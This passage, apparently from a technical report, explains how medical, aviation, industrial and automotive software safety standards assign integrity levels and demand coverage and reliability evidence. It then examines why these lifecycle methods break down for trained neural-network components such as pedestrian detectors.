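|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 (medical devices) | A, B, C | The worst injury that a software failure could contribute to | Which clauses apply |
| DO-178C (aircraft) | E, D, C, B, A | The effect of a failure on the aircraft and the people in it | Number of objectives: 0, 26, 62, 69, 71 |
| IEC 61508 (industry in general) | SIL 1, 2, 3, 4 | How far the safety function must reduce the risk | Recommended techniques, and the target failure rate of the whole safety function |
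| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | ASIL A, B, C, D | Severity, exposure and the driver's control | Recommended methods, and limits on random hardware failures |

IEC 62304 is the least detailed of the four. Class A software needs written requirements but no documented architecture. Class B adds the architecture and class C adds the detailed design of every unit. The standard does not prescribe a technique for testing a class C unit or a measure of how thorough the tests must be. The Johner Institute reports that a second edition, still in draft, would use levels of "process rigor", and that members of the German committee are discussing whether manufacturers could bring back classes B and C through their own development plans.

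Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 26 objectives for level D and 62 for level C, the biggest increase from one level to the next. At level D, the maker tests the software against its high-level requirements, which describe what it does as seen from outside. From level C upwards, the maker must also write low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from, and review and test the software against them. Level A has two more objectives than level B. One is a stricter measure of test thoroughness, and the other covers machine code that the compiler (the program that translates source code for the computer) has added and that nobody can trace to the source code. Level A also requires independence for more of the objectives.

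Rapita Systems lists a failure rate next to each level, down to one in a billion per flight hour for level A. That figure is the limit for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system, not a failure rate for the program itself.

Under IEC 61508, a function that operates continuously may fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours at safety integrity level (SIL) 1, and once in 100 million hours at SIL 4. For software, the standard instead lists techniques and marks them as recommended or highly recommended depending on the level. A maker that leaves out a highly recommended technique must explain why. The level also determines who carries out the final assessment, from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4.

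Car makers calculate the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from three scores. Severity runs from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means drivers would find the situation difficult or impossible to control. A hazard with the highest score on all three gets ASIL D, and each step down on any score lowers the level by one. A hazard with scores of 3, 4 and 2 is ASIL C. Two more steps down make it ASIL A, and below that ordinary quality management is enough.

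ISO 26262 then uses the grade in tables much like those of IEC 61508. For unit tests, it highly recommends checking at ASIL A and B that the tests have run every statement, and from ASIL B upwards that they have taken every branch. It recommends the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage, for ASIL A to C and highly recommends it for ASIL D. IEC 61508 likewise recommends this measure for SIL 1 to 3 and highly recommends it for SIL 4, while DO-178C makes it an objective at level A.

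Despite these differences, the records the standards require overlap heavily. The checking tool adacovex applies the same four checks of evidence to aircraft and medical software and changes only the labels, according to its *IEC 62304 Software Safety Classes*. Two concern trace links, one is whether the software's tests pass, and one is how much of the code the maker has mathematically proved. Using so few checks for both standards also suggests that a tool can judge little, since none of the four would find a wrong requirement.

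### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code or decision logic the tests have exercised. It is meant to show where tests written from the requirements have missed something in the code. The imaginary pump's alarm rule illustrates the main measures. The alarm must sound if the steady flow of drug stays too high for more than five minutes, or at once if the drug flows freely. A programmer might write this condition as "(A and B) or C", where A means the flow is too high, B means a timer has passed five minutes, and C means the pump has detected free flow.

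Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once, which a single test that sets off the alarm could do here. Decision coverage requires one test in which the whole expression is true and one in which it is false, such as tests 1 and 2 in the table below. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had written only "A", which would sound the alarm as soon as the flow rose and ignore the timer and the free-flow detector.

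Three conditions, each true or false, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires tests that show each condition changing the result by itself while the others stay the same. Four of the eight are enough:

| Test | A: flow too high | B: timer past five minutes | C: free flow | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
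| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Between tests 1 and 2, only A changes, and the alarm changes with it. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The conditions for test 2 can occur only briefly, after the flow returns to normal and before the timer resets, so the tester may have to set the timer artificially.

In general, a decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference hardly matters for three conditions, but Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of level A software from five aircraft units that found two decisions with at least 36 conditions each. At 100 tests a second, trying all 2³⁶ combinations would take almost 22 years, while 37 tests could be enough for MC/DC. Such decisions are rare, and more than four-fifths of the roughly 20,000 in the survey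 had a single condition. NASA advises its engineers to rewrite a requirement, if possible, so that it does not combine several conditions.

Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss a mistake in the code. Suppose the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place and wrote "A and (B or C)". All four tests would still give the expected results, and they would achieve MC/DC for the faulty expression too. The two versions differ only when C is true and A is false, for instance when the pump detects free flow while a broken flow sensor reports a normal rate. A pump running the faulty code would then stay silent. A fifth test, with only C true, would reveal the error, but MC/DC does not require it.

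Coverage is more useful for finding code that the tests never reach. Suppose a programmer added a shortcut for service engineers that makes the Patient Bolus Checker skip its check when a hidden setting is on. The shortcut isn't in the requirements, so no tester writes a test for it. All the tests pass, but the coverage report shows a line that never ran.

Hayhurst and colleagues explain that, under DO-178B, someone must first find out why such a line is there. The tester should not simply write a test from the code, because the expected result would then come from the code too, and the test would confirm whatever the programmer had done. If the pump needs the line, the maker adds a requirement, considers the effect on safety and tests against the requirement. If a requirement existed and the tester overlooked it, the maker adds the missing test. If the line serves no purpose, the maker removes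 it, which is the obvious choice for the hidden shortcut.

Coverage cannot reveal missing code. If the programmer had forgotten the check for free flow, there would be no line to leave uncovered, and the report could show 100 percent. A test written from the requirement that the alarm must sound at once would catch the omission. Reviewers therefore have to read test results and coverage together. Both depend on the list of requirements, which provides the expected result of each test and allows a reviewer to call the shortcut unintended.

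The earlier steps have the same dependence. The reviewer of the Patient Bolus Checker compares its code with its design, the architects start from the requirement for a minimum time between doses, and that requirement addresses a hazard. Hayhurst and colleagues sum up verification at its most abstract as the question "are we building the system right?", which people can answer only if they have already described the system they want. Every step assumes that people specify the behaviour first and then check each more detailed version against the one before it. This order of work does not work when the behaviour comes from training data.

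## What a good process proves and what testing proves

Before an airliner enters service, its regulator wants to know how often the software could cause a disaster. The records required by a lifecycle-process standard show how carefully the maker worked, but not how often the software will fail. The maker could instead run the finished software for a long time and count the failures. Engineers have argued since about 1990 over how much each kind of evidence is worth, and neither comes close to showing that software meets the safety targets for aircraft.

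### How long a test has to last

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of r times per hour. Its faults are always present, but the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, so the failures look random. If a test of t hours is divided into n short steps, the program has a chance of about rt/n of failing in each step, and the probability that it completes the test without failing is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this probability approaches e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718.

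A program with a failure rate of r or worse therefore has at most this chance of getting through the whole test without failing. The tester chooses a small number, a, as the acceptable chance of being fooled by a lucky run, and sets e^(−rt) equal to a. Solving for the time gives:

t = −ln(a) / r

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a is 0.01, a failure-free test of this length lets the tester claim with 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below r. Since −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, the test has to last about 4.6 times as long as the average time between failures that the tester wants to claim.

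| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | The 99% figure in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 46,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 5,300 |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 525,000 |

The last row is the usual limit for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system. An annex of IEC 61508 gives the same 4.6 billion hours for the standard's highest integrity level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the figure.

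Running many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

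Testing is more practical for software that rarely has to act. A flight control program handles ten or more inputs every second, and each is a chance to fail. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to the same target would take about 16 days if a program received one input a month and a tester could try each input in a tenth of a second. They doubt that many real systems could be tested this quickly, because programs with infrequent inputs usually need longer to process each one, and somebody has to work out whether each answer is right.

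Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer may believe about a program that has run without failure for a given time. An observer with no earlier opinion should give it an even chance of running for the same time again, such as another thousand hours after the first thousand. The observer can believe after those first thousand hours that the program will probably last a million only if they believed it almost as firmly before the test began.

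### Debugging and duplicate programs

Testers usually remove the faults they find, so a program should improve during testing. Statisticians have built "reliability growth models" that extrapolate this improvement. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to failure data from a command and control system and estimated, after each batch of failures, how long the program would run before the next failure.

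| Failures so far | Total running time on test | Estimated time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, the testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This is one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini had consistently seen the same pattern. It occurs because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one of them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the program for a long time again.

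Butler and Finelli applied the extrapolation to a program from an earlier experiment. Removing the first few bugs had cut the program's chance of failing on any one input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another hope was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote on each answer. RTCA's committee doubted that anyone could measure the benefit, and an experiment by Knight and Leveson helps to explain why. They had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

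A test that finds no joint failures doesn't prove that software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, a tester who ran them for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure, conclude that the versions were independent, and overestimate the system's reliability about a thousandfold.

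### What a record of good practice shows

Littlewood and Strigini also used statistics to examine whether a trusted method of working can establish the number when testing can't. Suppose a company has used the same method on n projects and every product turned out to be as reliable as required. For an observer with no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that the next product will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8 percent that the next product falls short. The calculation also overstates the case for the method, because it assumes that the projects were alike and that somebody had checked each success.

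Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found little progress on this point. They called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what a maker could claim about a system's dependability on the basis of having followed the practices for its integrity level.

They also suggest that the standard links two different things, the chance that a program is perfect and the rate at which it fails if it isn't. Reviews, proofs and coverage measures aim to leave no faults, so they are evidence about the chance that the program is perfect. An assessor might be 90 percent sure that a program contains no dangerous fault and still have no idea how often it would fail if it did contain one.

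The few direct comparisons are discouraging. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a study of aircraft software developed to levels A and B of DO-178B. The researchers found no discernible difference between the levels in the anomalies that remained, many of which were serious and affected safety. In a survey that the Council also cites, 59 percent of respondents said that MC/DC, the main extra demand at level A, rarely revealed errors, and 12 percent said it never did. These findings make it difficult to argue that moving up a level improves safety by a known amount. They don't show that the process as a whole is useless, because level B is already demanding and the software at level A may be harder to write.

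### Why regulators ask for process anyway

Regulators outside software face the same choice, which Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can prescribe a technology when one solution suits every firm, and can set a limit on results when it can measure them. Management-based rules, which require firms to plan and manage their own risks, are attractive when neither is possible. A food inspector can't test every sausage, and factories differ too much for one set of instructions. The law therefore has each factory find and monitor the points where contamination could enter, since the factory knows its production line far better than the inspector does.

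There is good reason to regulate the process of developing safety-critical software, even without proof that each prescribed step works. Nobody can measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours in advance, an insulin pump has little in common with a brake controller, and the maker knows its code better than any assessor. The danger is that a firm will write its plan to satisfy the inspector but work some other way, and the inspector may see only the plan.

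Something like this happened with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of software. The National Research Council describes how a vendor typically hired a contractor to write the documents the scheme required, which a second team then read. A product could pass without the evaluators understanding in depth how it worked. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars on the evaluation of Windows 2000, which still had many security flaws. For the next version, Windows Server 2003, its engineers analysed likely attacks and ran tools that search code for errors. Before any evaluation, that version had about half Windows 2000's rate of critical flaws. A member of the Council's committee had worked on this comparison at Microsoft, so the account is not independent, but the committee found no evidence elsewhere that evaluated products had fewer flaws.

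Even honest assessors can disagree when the evidence is a set of documents. DO-178B contains few detailed criteria for its checklists, so one assessor might accept a project in which another found numerous deficiencies. Authorities responded with more guidance and special training, which made the results more consistent and the rules more prescriptive.

### The case for direct evidence

The 2007 National Research Council report objects most to inferring extreme reliability from a good process. Its summary calls such claims for the most critical systems "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". The report would instead require the developer to state exactly which properties the system has, under which conditions and with what level of confidence, and to support the claim with evidence that an outsider can check. The developer may choose any method. The result is a dependability case, which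 is closely related to a safety case.

In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, does not expect testing alone to show that software is dependable. To claim with 99 percent confidence that a program fails on fewer than one input in a thousand, a tester needs about 5,000 tests without a failure. If earlier testing has turned up ten bugs, the tester needs nearer 20,000. Jackson treats each bug as a sign that there are more, though programmers tend to feel reassured when they find and fix one. The rest of the evidence has to come from analysis of the design and code.

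He also wants developers to state the critical property in terms of the physical world. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software had to block reverse thrust while the aircraft was in the air, and in Jackson's simplified account it did so by allowing reverse thrust only when it received signals that the wheels were turning. The tyres slid on the water, the wheels did not turn, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway with its reversers blocked. If the requirement had referred to the aircraft being on the ground, someone might have asked whether turning wheels were a reliable sign of that.

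The National Research Council expects that developers can collect convincing direct evidence at reasonable cost only for components that are small by modern standards, so developers have to isolate the critical functions from everything else. A few kinds of software already allow a direct estimate of reliability. For these, Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that a maker who merely follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

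### The reply from aviation's safety record

Defenders of DO-178B can point to its safety record since 1992. Daniels and Tudor count about 27,000 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with the standard. They report that in that time no airliner was destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements.

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, shows that airliners' safety record is far better than testing alone could have demonstrated. If tests can rule out dangerous failures more frequent than one in 10,000 hours, an aircraft has 100 critical systems, and the world's airliners fly 50 million hours a year, the test results would be compatible with 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents was about 40, from all causes.

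The formula from the start of this section gives a rough upper limit on the accident rate implied by this record. At 50 million hours a year, 30 years come to 1.5 billion hours. If none of those hours contained an accident of the kind Daniels and Tudor describe, the rate is below about two in a billion hours, with 95 percent confidence. The fleet was smaller in the 1990s, so the true limit is somewhat higher, but still remarkably low. It applies to the average over many programs, and nobody could have known it when the first of them entered service.

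It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the standard. The National Research Council thinks much of the benefit may come from the safety culture that DO-178B encourages, with its attention to detail and aversion to risk. Aircraft also have backup systems and trained pilots, so a software failure does not always cause an accident. In one near miss in August 2005, the instruments on a Boeing 777 out of Perth showed the pilot that the plane was both flying too fast and about to stall. A sensor had failed earlier, and a software flaw kept the computer from checking the sensor's status again after a restart.

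Another explanation, from Bishop, is that airlines and makers learn from failures. In his example, a program has one dangerous fault. Each time it causes a failure, investigators have a 10 percent chance of finding and correcting it, so the expected number of failures across the fleet is ten. If one failure in a thousand leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is 0.01, provided the aircraft stay on the ground during each attempted repair. If they keep flying and each repair takes three months, the figure roughly doubles. These inputs are estimates, and Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not accept the argument and that the first passengers would bear more of the risk. Still, learning from failures could make software much safer over its lifetime than anyone could show when it enters service.

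Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical testing of software. The formula assumes the same chance of failure on every run, and their counterexample is a program that works for 65,535 runs, then fails on the next because a counter overflows. The Therac-25 had a similar fault, which skipped a check on every 256th pass. They would rely on mathematical proof where possible, and Tudor's company sells tools for it. Their example is a fair warning about programs that store information between runs, but it doesn't support the process argument, because rejecting the failure rate from testing leaves the maker without one.

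### A wrong requirement: the Boeing 737 MAX

The safety record that Daniels and Tudor cite counts only accidents in which software failed to implement its requirements, so it excludes two crashes that killed 346 people.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which read that angle from a single sensor. If the reading was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

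Daniels and Tudor point out that the flight-control software MCAS did what its requirements specified in two crashes. On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered all but the last few movements before the aircraft hit the sea. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after one sensor read 59 degrees higher than the other.

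Boeing had considered the hazard. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report from the US accident investigators, describes how Boeing's engineers moved the tail in a simulator as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. They rated unintended activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". But they did not simulate the sensor fault that set off MCAS on the real flights, which also shook the captain's control column and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement of the tail and correct it at once, but the crews of the two accident flights, and of the Lion Air flight just before the first, did not respond as assumed, and each crew responded differently.

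The FAA's guidance allowed those assumptions but, according to the NTSB, gave no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, repeated the simulator assessment and kept the same rating. Daniels suggested in a mailing-list discussion, *Correctness by Construction* (2020), that the engineers had considered only a single activation, not a series that would drive the tail to its limit. Another contributor knew of no rule requiring makers to reassess a failure's safety rating after analysing how pilots recover from it.

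Reviewers who followed the trace links for MCAS could have found a requirement, code that met it and tests that the code passed. A higher software level would have added more checks of the code against the same requirement. The mistake was in the hazard assessment, which is part of the process and which Boeing carried out. A sound process can catch a wrong requirement, but only if the people doing the assessment think of the right situation. A higher rating might also have helped by making it harder to justify a design that depended on one sensor. *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (Lopes Rose and Leveson, 2024) examines the limits of the standards for this assessment, which are separate from DO-178C.

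Testing would not necessarily have done better. A tester who ran MCAS for a million hours with working sensors would have seen nothing wrong. The crashes also show that Bishop's argument depends on a fault being corrected before it causes another failure. The MAX kept flying after the first accident while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second came less than five months later.

### Counting failures when the software is learned

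The testing formula uses only the running time and the number of failures, so it applies equally to a program that someone wrote and to a trained pedestrian detector. One of Daniels and Tudor's objections also doesn't apply to a detector that handles each image separately. They accept that the chance of failure may be constant for software that stores nothing between runs, and such a detector stores nothing between images.

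Testers still have to avoid counting related images as separate tests. If a car films a woman with a pram for 30 seconds, the camera may record a thousand images of her, but they are closer to one test than to a thousand, because a detector that misses her in the first image will probably miss her in the second.

Two further conditions are harder to meet. The inputs must be representative of what the system will encounter in service, because a program's failure rate depends on its environment. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a failure rate from one environment to another, so the rate over a million dry miles in Phoenix is little guide to the rate in Detroit snow. The system must also stay the same. Daniels and Tudor note that a tester who changes the software has to start again or justify keeping the earlier data.

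Testing is closer to practical for cars. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 3.0 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At that speed, the human rate is roughly one death in 3.7 million hours, a target some 270 times easier to meet than the one for aircraft systems.

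Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since collected a good part of that distance. Kusano and colleagues at the company compared its crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, 2025). Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). Crashes that caused serious injury or death were about 85 percent less frequent.

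This is strong evidence about injuries, and it doesn't depend on a specification of what a pedestrian looks like. It is much weaker evidence about deaths alone. At the rate in the RAND report, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so even a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a better than even chance of causing none. The company's own researchers produced the figures, although they took the crashes from federally required reports.

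Waymo updated its software during those miles, so they cover a series of versions. If each version was at least as safe as the one before, the latest is at least as safe as the average. But the crash count can't show whether an update released yesterday is as safe as the version it replaced.

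## Where the software lifecycle fails when behaviour is learned

The maker of a driverless car needs evidence from how it built the software, because crash counts alone are not enough. When car makers began training networks to recognise pedestrians, the standard for such evidence was ISO 26262. Three researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada checked which of its rules still made sense for a learned component.

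### Two audits of the car standard

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) carried out the first detailed audit of this kind in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They looked for passages that apply to software but would need to be different for a trained model than for a written program. They found five problem areas: hazards, faults, training sets, the extent of machine learning in the design, and the list of software techniques.

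The standard's definition of a hazard covers only harm from a malfunction. But a driver who overestimates an assistance system may stop watching the road even when the system works as designed, so the audit recommends a wider definition. Learned components also have their own kinds of fault, such as a bad training set or an unsuitable network structure, which developers need special tools to find. The resulting failures are more familiar, though. Like a faulty program, the component gives a wrong output for some input, and the existing failure analysis can handle that.

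ISO 26262 expects a complete specification, and using a training set instead causes problems. The standard also relies on an architecture of small components, each with its own function, so it matters how much of the system is learned. Some developers train a single "end-to-end" network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Any internal structure in such a network can change completely when developers retrain it, and Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging the design. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) reports that people in the industry repeatedly described a move towards such networks.

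The software part of ISO 26262 lists 75 techniques, 34 of them for single units. Salay and colleagues sorted the 34 by whether they would work on a learned component, assuming that programmers would still write the architecture. Many, such as testing at boundary values, work unchanged because they don't depend on what is inside the component. Fault injection also works, since a tester can break links in a network or randomly change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, would need adapting. About 40 percent of the unit techniques do not apply at all, such as a rule against using one variable name for two purposes, which has no counterpart in a network. The highly recommended techniques that still applied mostly belonged to the lower integrity levels.

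Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard describe each technique by its intent. For example, the rule about variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide a bug, so the standard could ask for any accepted technique that makes the implementation clearer. This would also help programmers whose languages fit the present rules badly. But the proposal only works if such techniques exist, and Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, found no generally accepted design principles that would do for trained models what the standard's coding rules do for programs.

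In that second audit, Salay and Czarnecki went through the software part requirement by requirement. They traced most of the difficulty to the lack of a specification and to people's inability to interpret the inside of a neural network. They then calculated how much of the standard's verification (reviews, analysis and proof) would remain usable despite each obstacle, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones.

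| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Both obstacles usually apply to a pedestrian detector. Salay and Czarnecki do not score that case, but a method that works despite both obstacles must also work when only one is present. Therefore, at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can still work.

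Their first recommendation is to avoid machine learning where possible. Engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and write a program that does it with radar or laser sensors, but they cannot do the same for "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, the first requirement may be enough for a car that only has to avoid collisions, but not for one that must choose which of two obstacles to hit.

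For a frozen neural network that serves as one component of a larger system, the lifecycle divides roughly as follows.

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, version control, quality assurance | Survives | These apply to data and weights as well as to code |
| Hazard analysis | Survives with additions | It must also cover harm without a malfunction |
| Requirements | Needs adapting | Developers can specify some of the behaviour, and the data |
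| Architecture | Survives | Programmers still divide the system into components |
| Coding rules and code review | Fails for the weights | Nobody writes the weights or can read them |
| Tests based on requirements | Needs adapting | The expected result may exist only as a label on a picture |
| Trace links | Fails inside the network | No group of weights corresponds to a requirement |
| Structural coverage | Fails | Almost any input exercises all the code |
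| Control of changes | Needs adapting | The maker can record a change but not confine its effects |

### Examples in place of a specification

The infusion pump's minimum interval between doses applies to every press of the button, including presses that no tester has tried, but a training set specifies the right answer only for the pictures in it. Even a set that represents ordinary traffic well may contain few of the most dangerous situations, because they are rare. The model's agreement with the training examples is also not independent evidence that the model is right, because the algorithm adjusts the model until it agrees with them.

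Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write the strongest partial specification they can. One rule might say that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, which excludes some wrong answers. Another might say that anything standing upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian. That rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair. More fundamentally, if developers cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, they cannot define a leg that way either. Rules about changes to the image avoid the need for such definitions. For example, if the detector finds a person, it should still find that person when the image moves one pixel to the right or when snow is falling.

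The developers would also specify the training data, requiring more examples of the riskiest situations. A reviewer could then check whether these requirements were met. But a detector that meets all the rules, and was trained on data that met every requirement, could still miss the woman with a pram.

### Weights, trace links and coverage

In the pump, trace links connect the rule about early doses to a small unit of code, the Patient Bolus Checker. A pedestrian detector's behaviour depends on millions of weights, and no engineer can point to the ones that deal with wheelchairs. A reviewer of the detector therefore can't establish that each requirement has an implementation, or that every part of the implementation has a reason to exist.

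Makers can still trace where a model came from. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) comes from Xwing, a company that trained a network to spot other aircraft. It lists five things that determine what a frozen model does with an image: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished model, and the image itself. If both training and operation are free of random variation, a maker that stores the first four can reproduce the model exactly. An investigator could then find out which pictures were used to train a faulty detector, but not which weights caused the fault.

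Structural coverage fails for a simpler reason. The code of a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, with very few branches, so the computer runs nearly the same lines for any picture. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input achieved 100 percent code coverage. In the pump, a line that never ran could expose a hidden shortcut, but a network's unwanted behaviour is in its weights, so there is no such line to find.

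Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as measuring how many of the network's neurons the tests activate. Salay and Czarnecki think such measures could serve the same purpose. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces unchanged, is more cautious. It accepts structural coverage for the code that describes a model but warns that coverage reveals less there than in ordinary code, and that testers may struggle to cover the range of possible inputs.

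### Retraining

When the pump lost its record of the last dose after a restart, the maker could change one requirement and one unit, then repeat the tests that the change might affect. Suppose instead that engineers add 5,000 pictures of prams to a detector's training set. Training adjusts weights throughout the network, so the new version may recognise prams but start missing cyclists. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, safety engineers normally design the remedy for each risk so that they can test it separately, but data added for one risk can weaken a network's handling of another.

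Salay and colleagues point out that training repeatedly on the same data can produce models that behave similarly but have very different weights. A maker can prevent this by fixing every source of randomness, but that doesn't help once the data change. The maker then has no sound basis for skipping any of the old tests, and earlier safety assessments lose much of their value.

The paperwork can also fall behind the software. Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 16 people from car makers, suppliers and research institutes, most of them in Sweden, between March and June 2025. The interviewees described software updates that outpaced validation, and written requirements that no longer matched what the system did. The interviews can't show how common this is. Ordinary software has the same problem, but a reviewer can at least compare its requirements with the code.

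### Release with known errors

ISO 26262 requires tests to show that a unit functions as specified. Salay and Czarnecki conclude that every failed test is serious, at every integrity level. This is reasonable for written code, since a programmer can fix the result for any input known to cause a failure. Developers of a learned component normally expect some errors on the test set, and reducing one kind of error may increase another.

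In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) consider a system that sorts objects into two overlapping groups by a single number. Because the groups overlap, no cut-off eliminates both kinds of error. For example, a detector might score pictures so that empty streets average 0 and streets with a person average 4, with both sets of scores following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the cut-off at 2, the detector misses 2.3 percent of people and raises a false alarm on 2.3 percent of empty streets. Moving the cut-off to 1 reduces the misses to 0.13 percent but raises the false alarms to 16 percent.

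Developers could add the failed test pictures to the training data until the detector passed them all. Passing would then no longer show how it handles unfamiliar pictures. Gariel and colleagues propose keeping a separate set for certification, preferably collected by an independent party.

"No known defects" therefore cannot be the condition for release. Salay and Czarnecki would set a maximum error rate based on the safety requirements and the integrity level, and add safeguards around the component if it cannot meet that rate. They would also have someone check why the detector passed its tests. If pictures with pedestrians happened to be brighter than those without, a detector could score well by measuring brightness.

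### A way through at level D

Dmitriev and colleagues asked whether a neural network could satisfy the existing aircraft software standard, DO-178C. They chose level D, the lowest level that has any objectives, and considered only models that are frozen after training.

Dmitriev and colleagues' solution depends on how they classify the network. Engineers train it as part of designing the aircraft system, then hand it to the software team as a finished model. DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, already allows programmers to write code directly from such a model. Under DO-178C, the network then counts as a set of low-level requirements, and people write the high-level requirements above it in ordinary text. The alternative was to treat the weights as a configuration file, but the standard would then require verifying all the behaviour that resulted from the file, which Dmitriev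 and colleagues considered impossible for a large network.

Since level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, nobody has to trace or review the network itself, or show that tests cover it. Dmitriev and colleagues found that an applicant could meet all the remaining objectives, which would let makers use networks for minor functions without waiting for a new standard.

The finding is as much about level D as about neural networks. Dmitriev and colleagues' tables show that an applicant at this level need not demonstrate that its high-level requirements are verifiable or that its algorithms are accurate, so "Detect debris on the runway" could pass as a requirement even if nobody had defined debris. That is tolerable where a failure would do little harm. They regard the traceability objectives of the higher levels as unachievable for a network, and left those levels to future work.

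### The entry on AI in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, the general standard for industry, mentions AI by name. A table of software architecture techniques in its third part marks "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels (SIL) 2 to 4. At SIL 1, as *AI at work* (2021) notes, the standard makes no recommendation for or against it.

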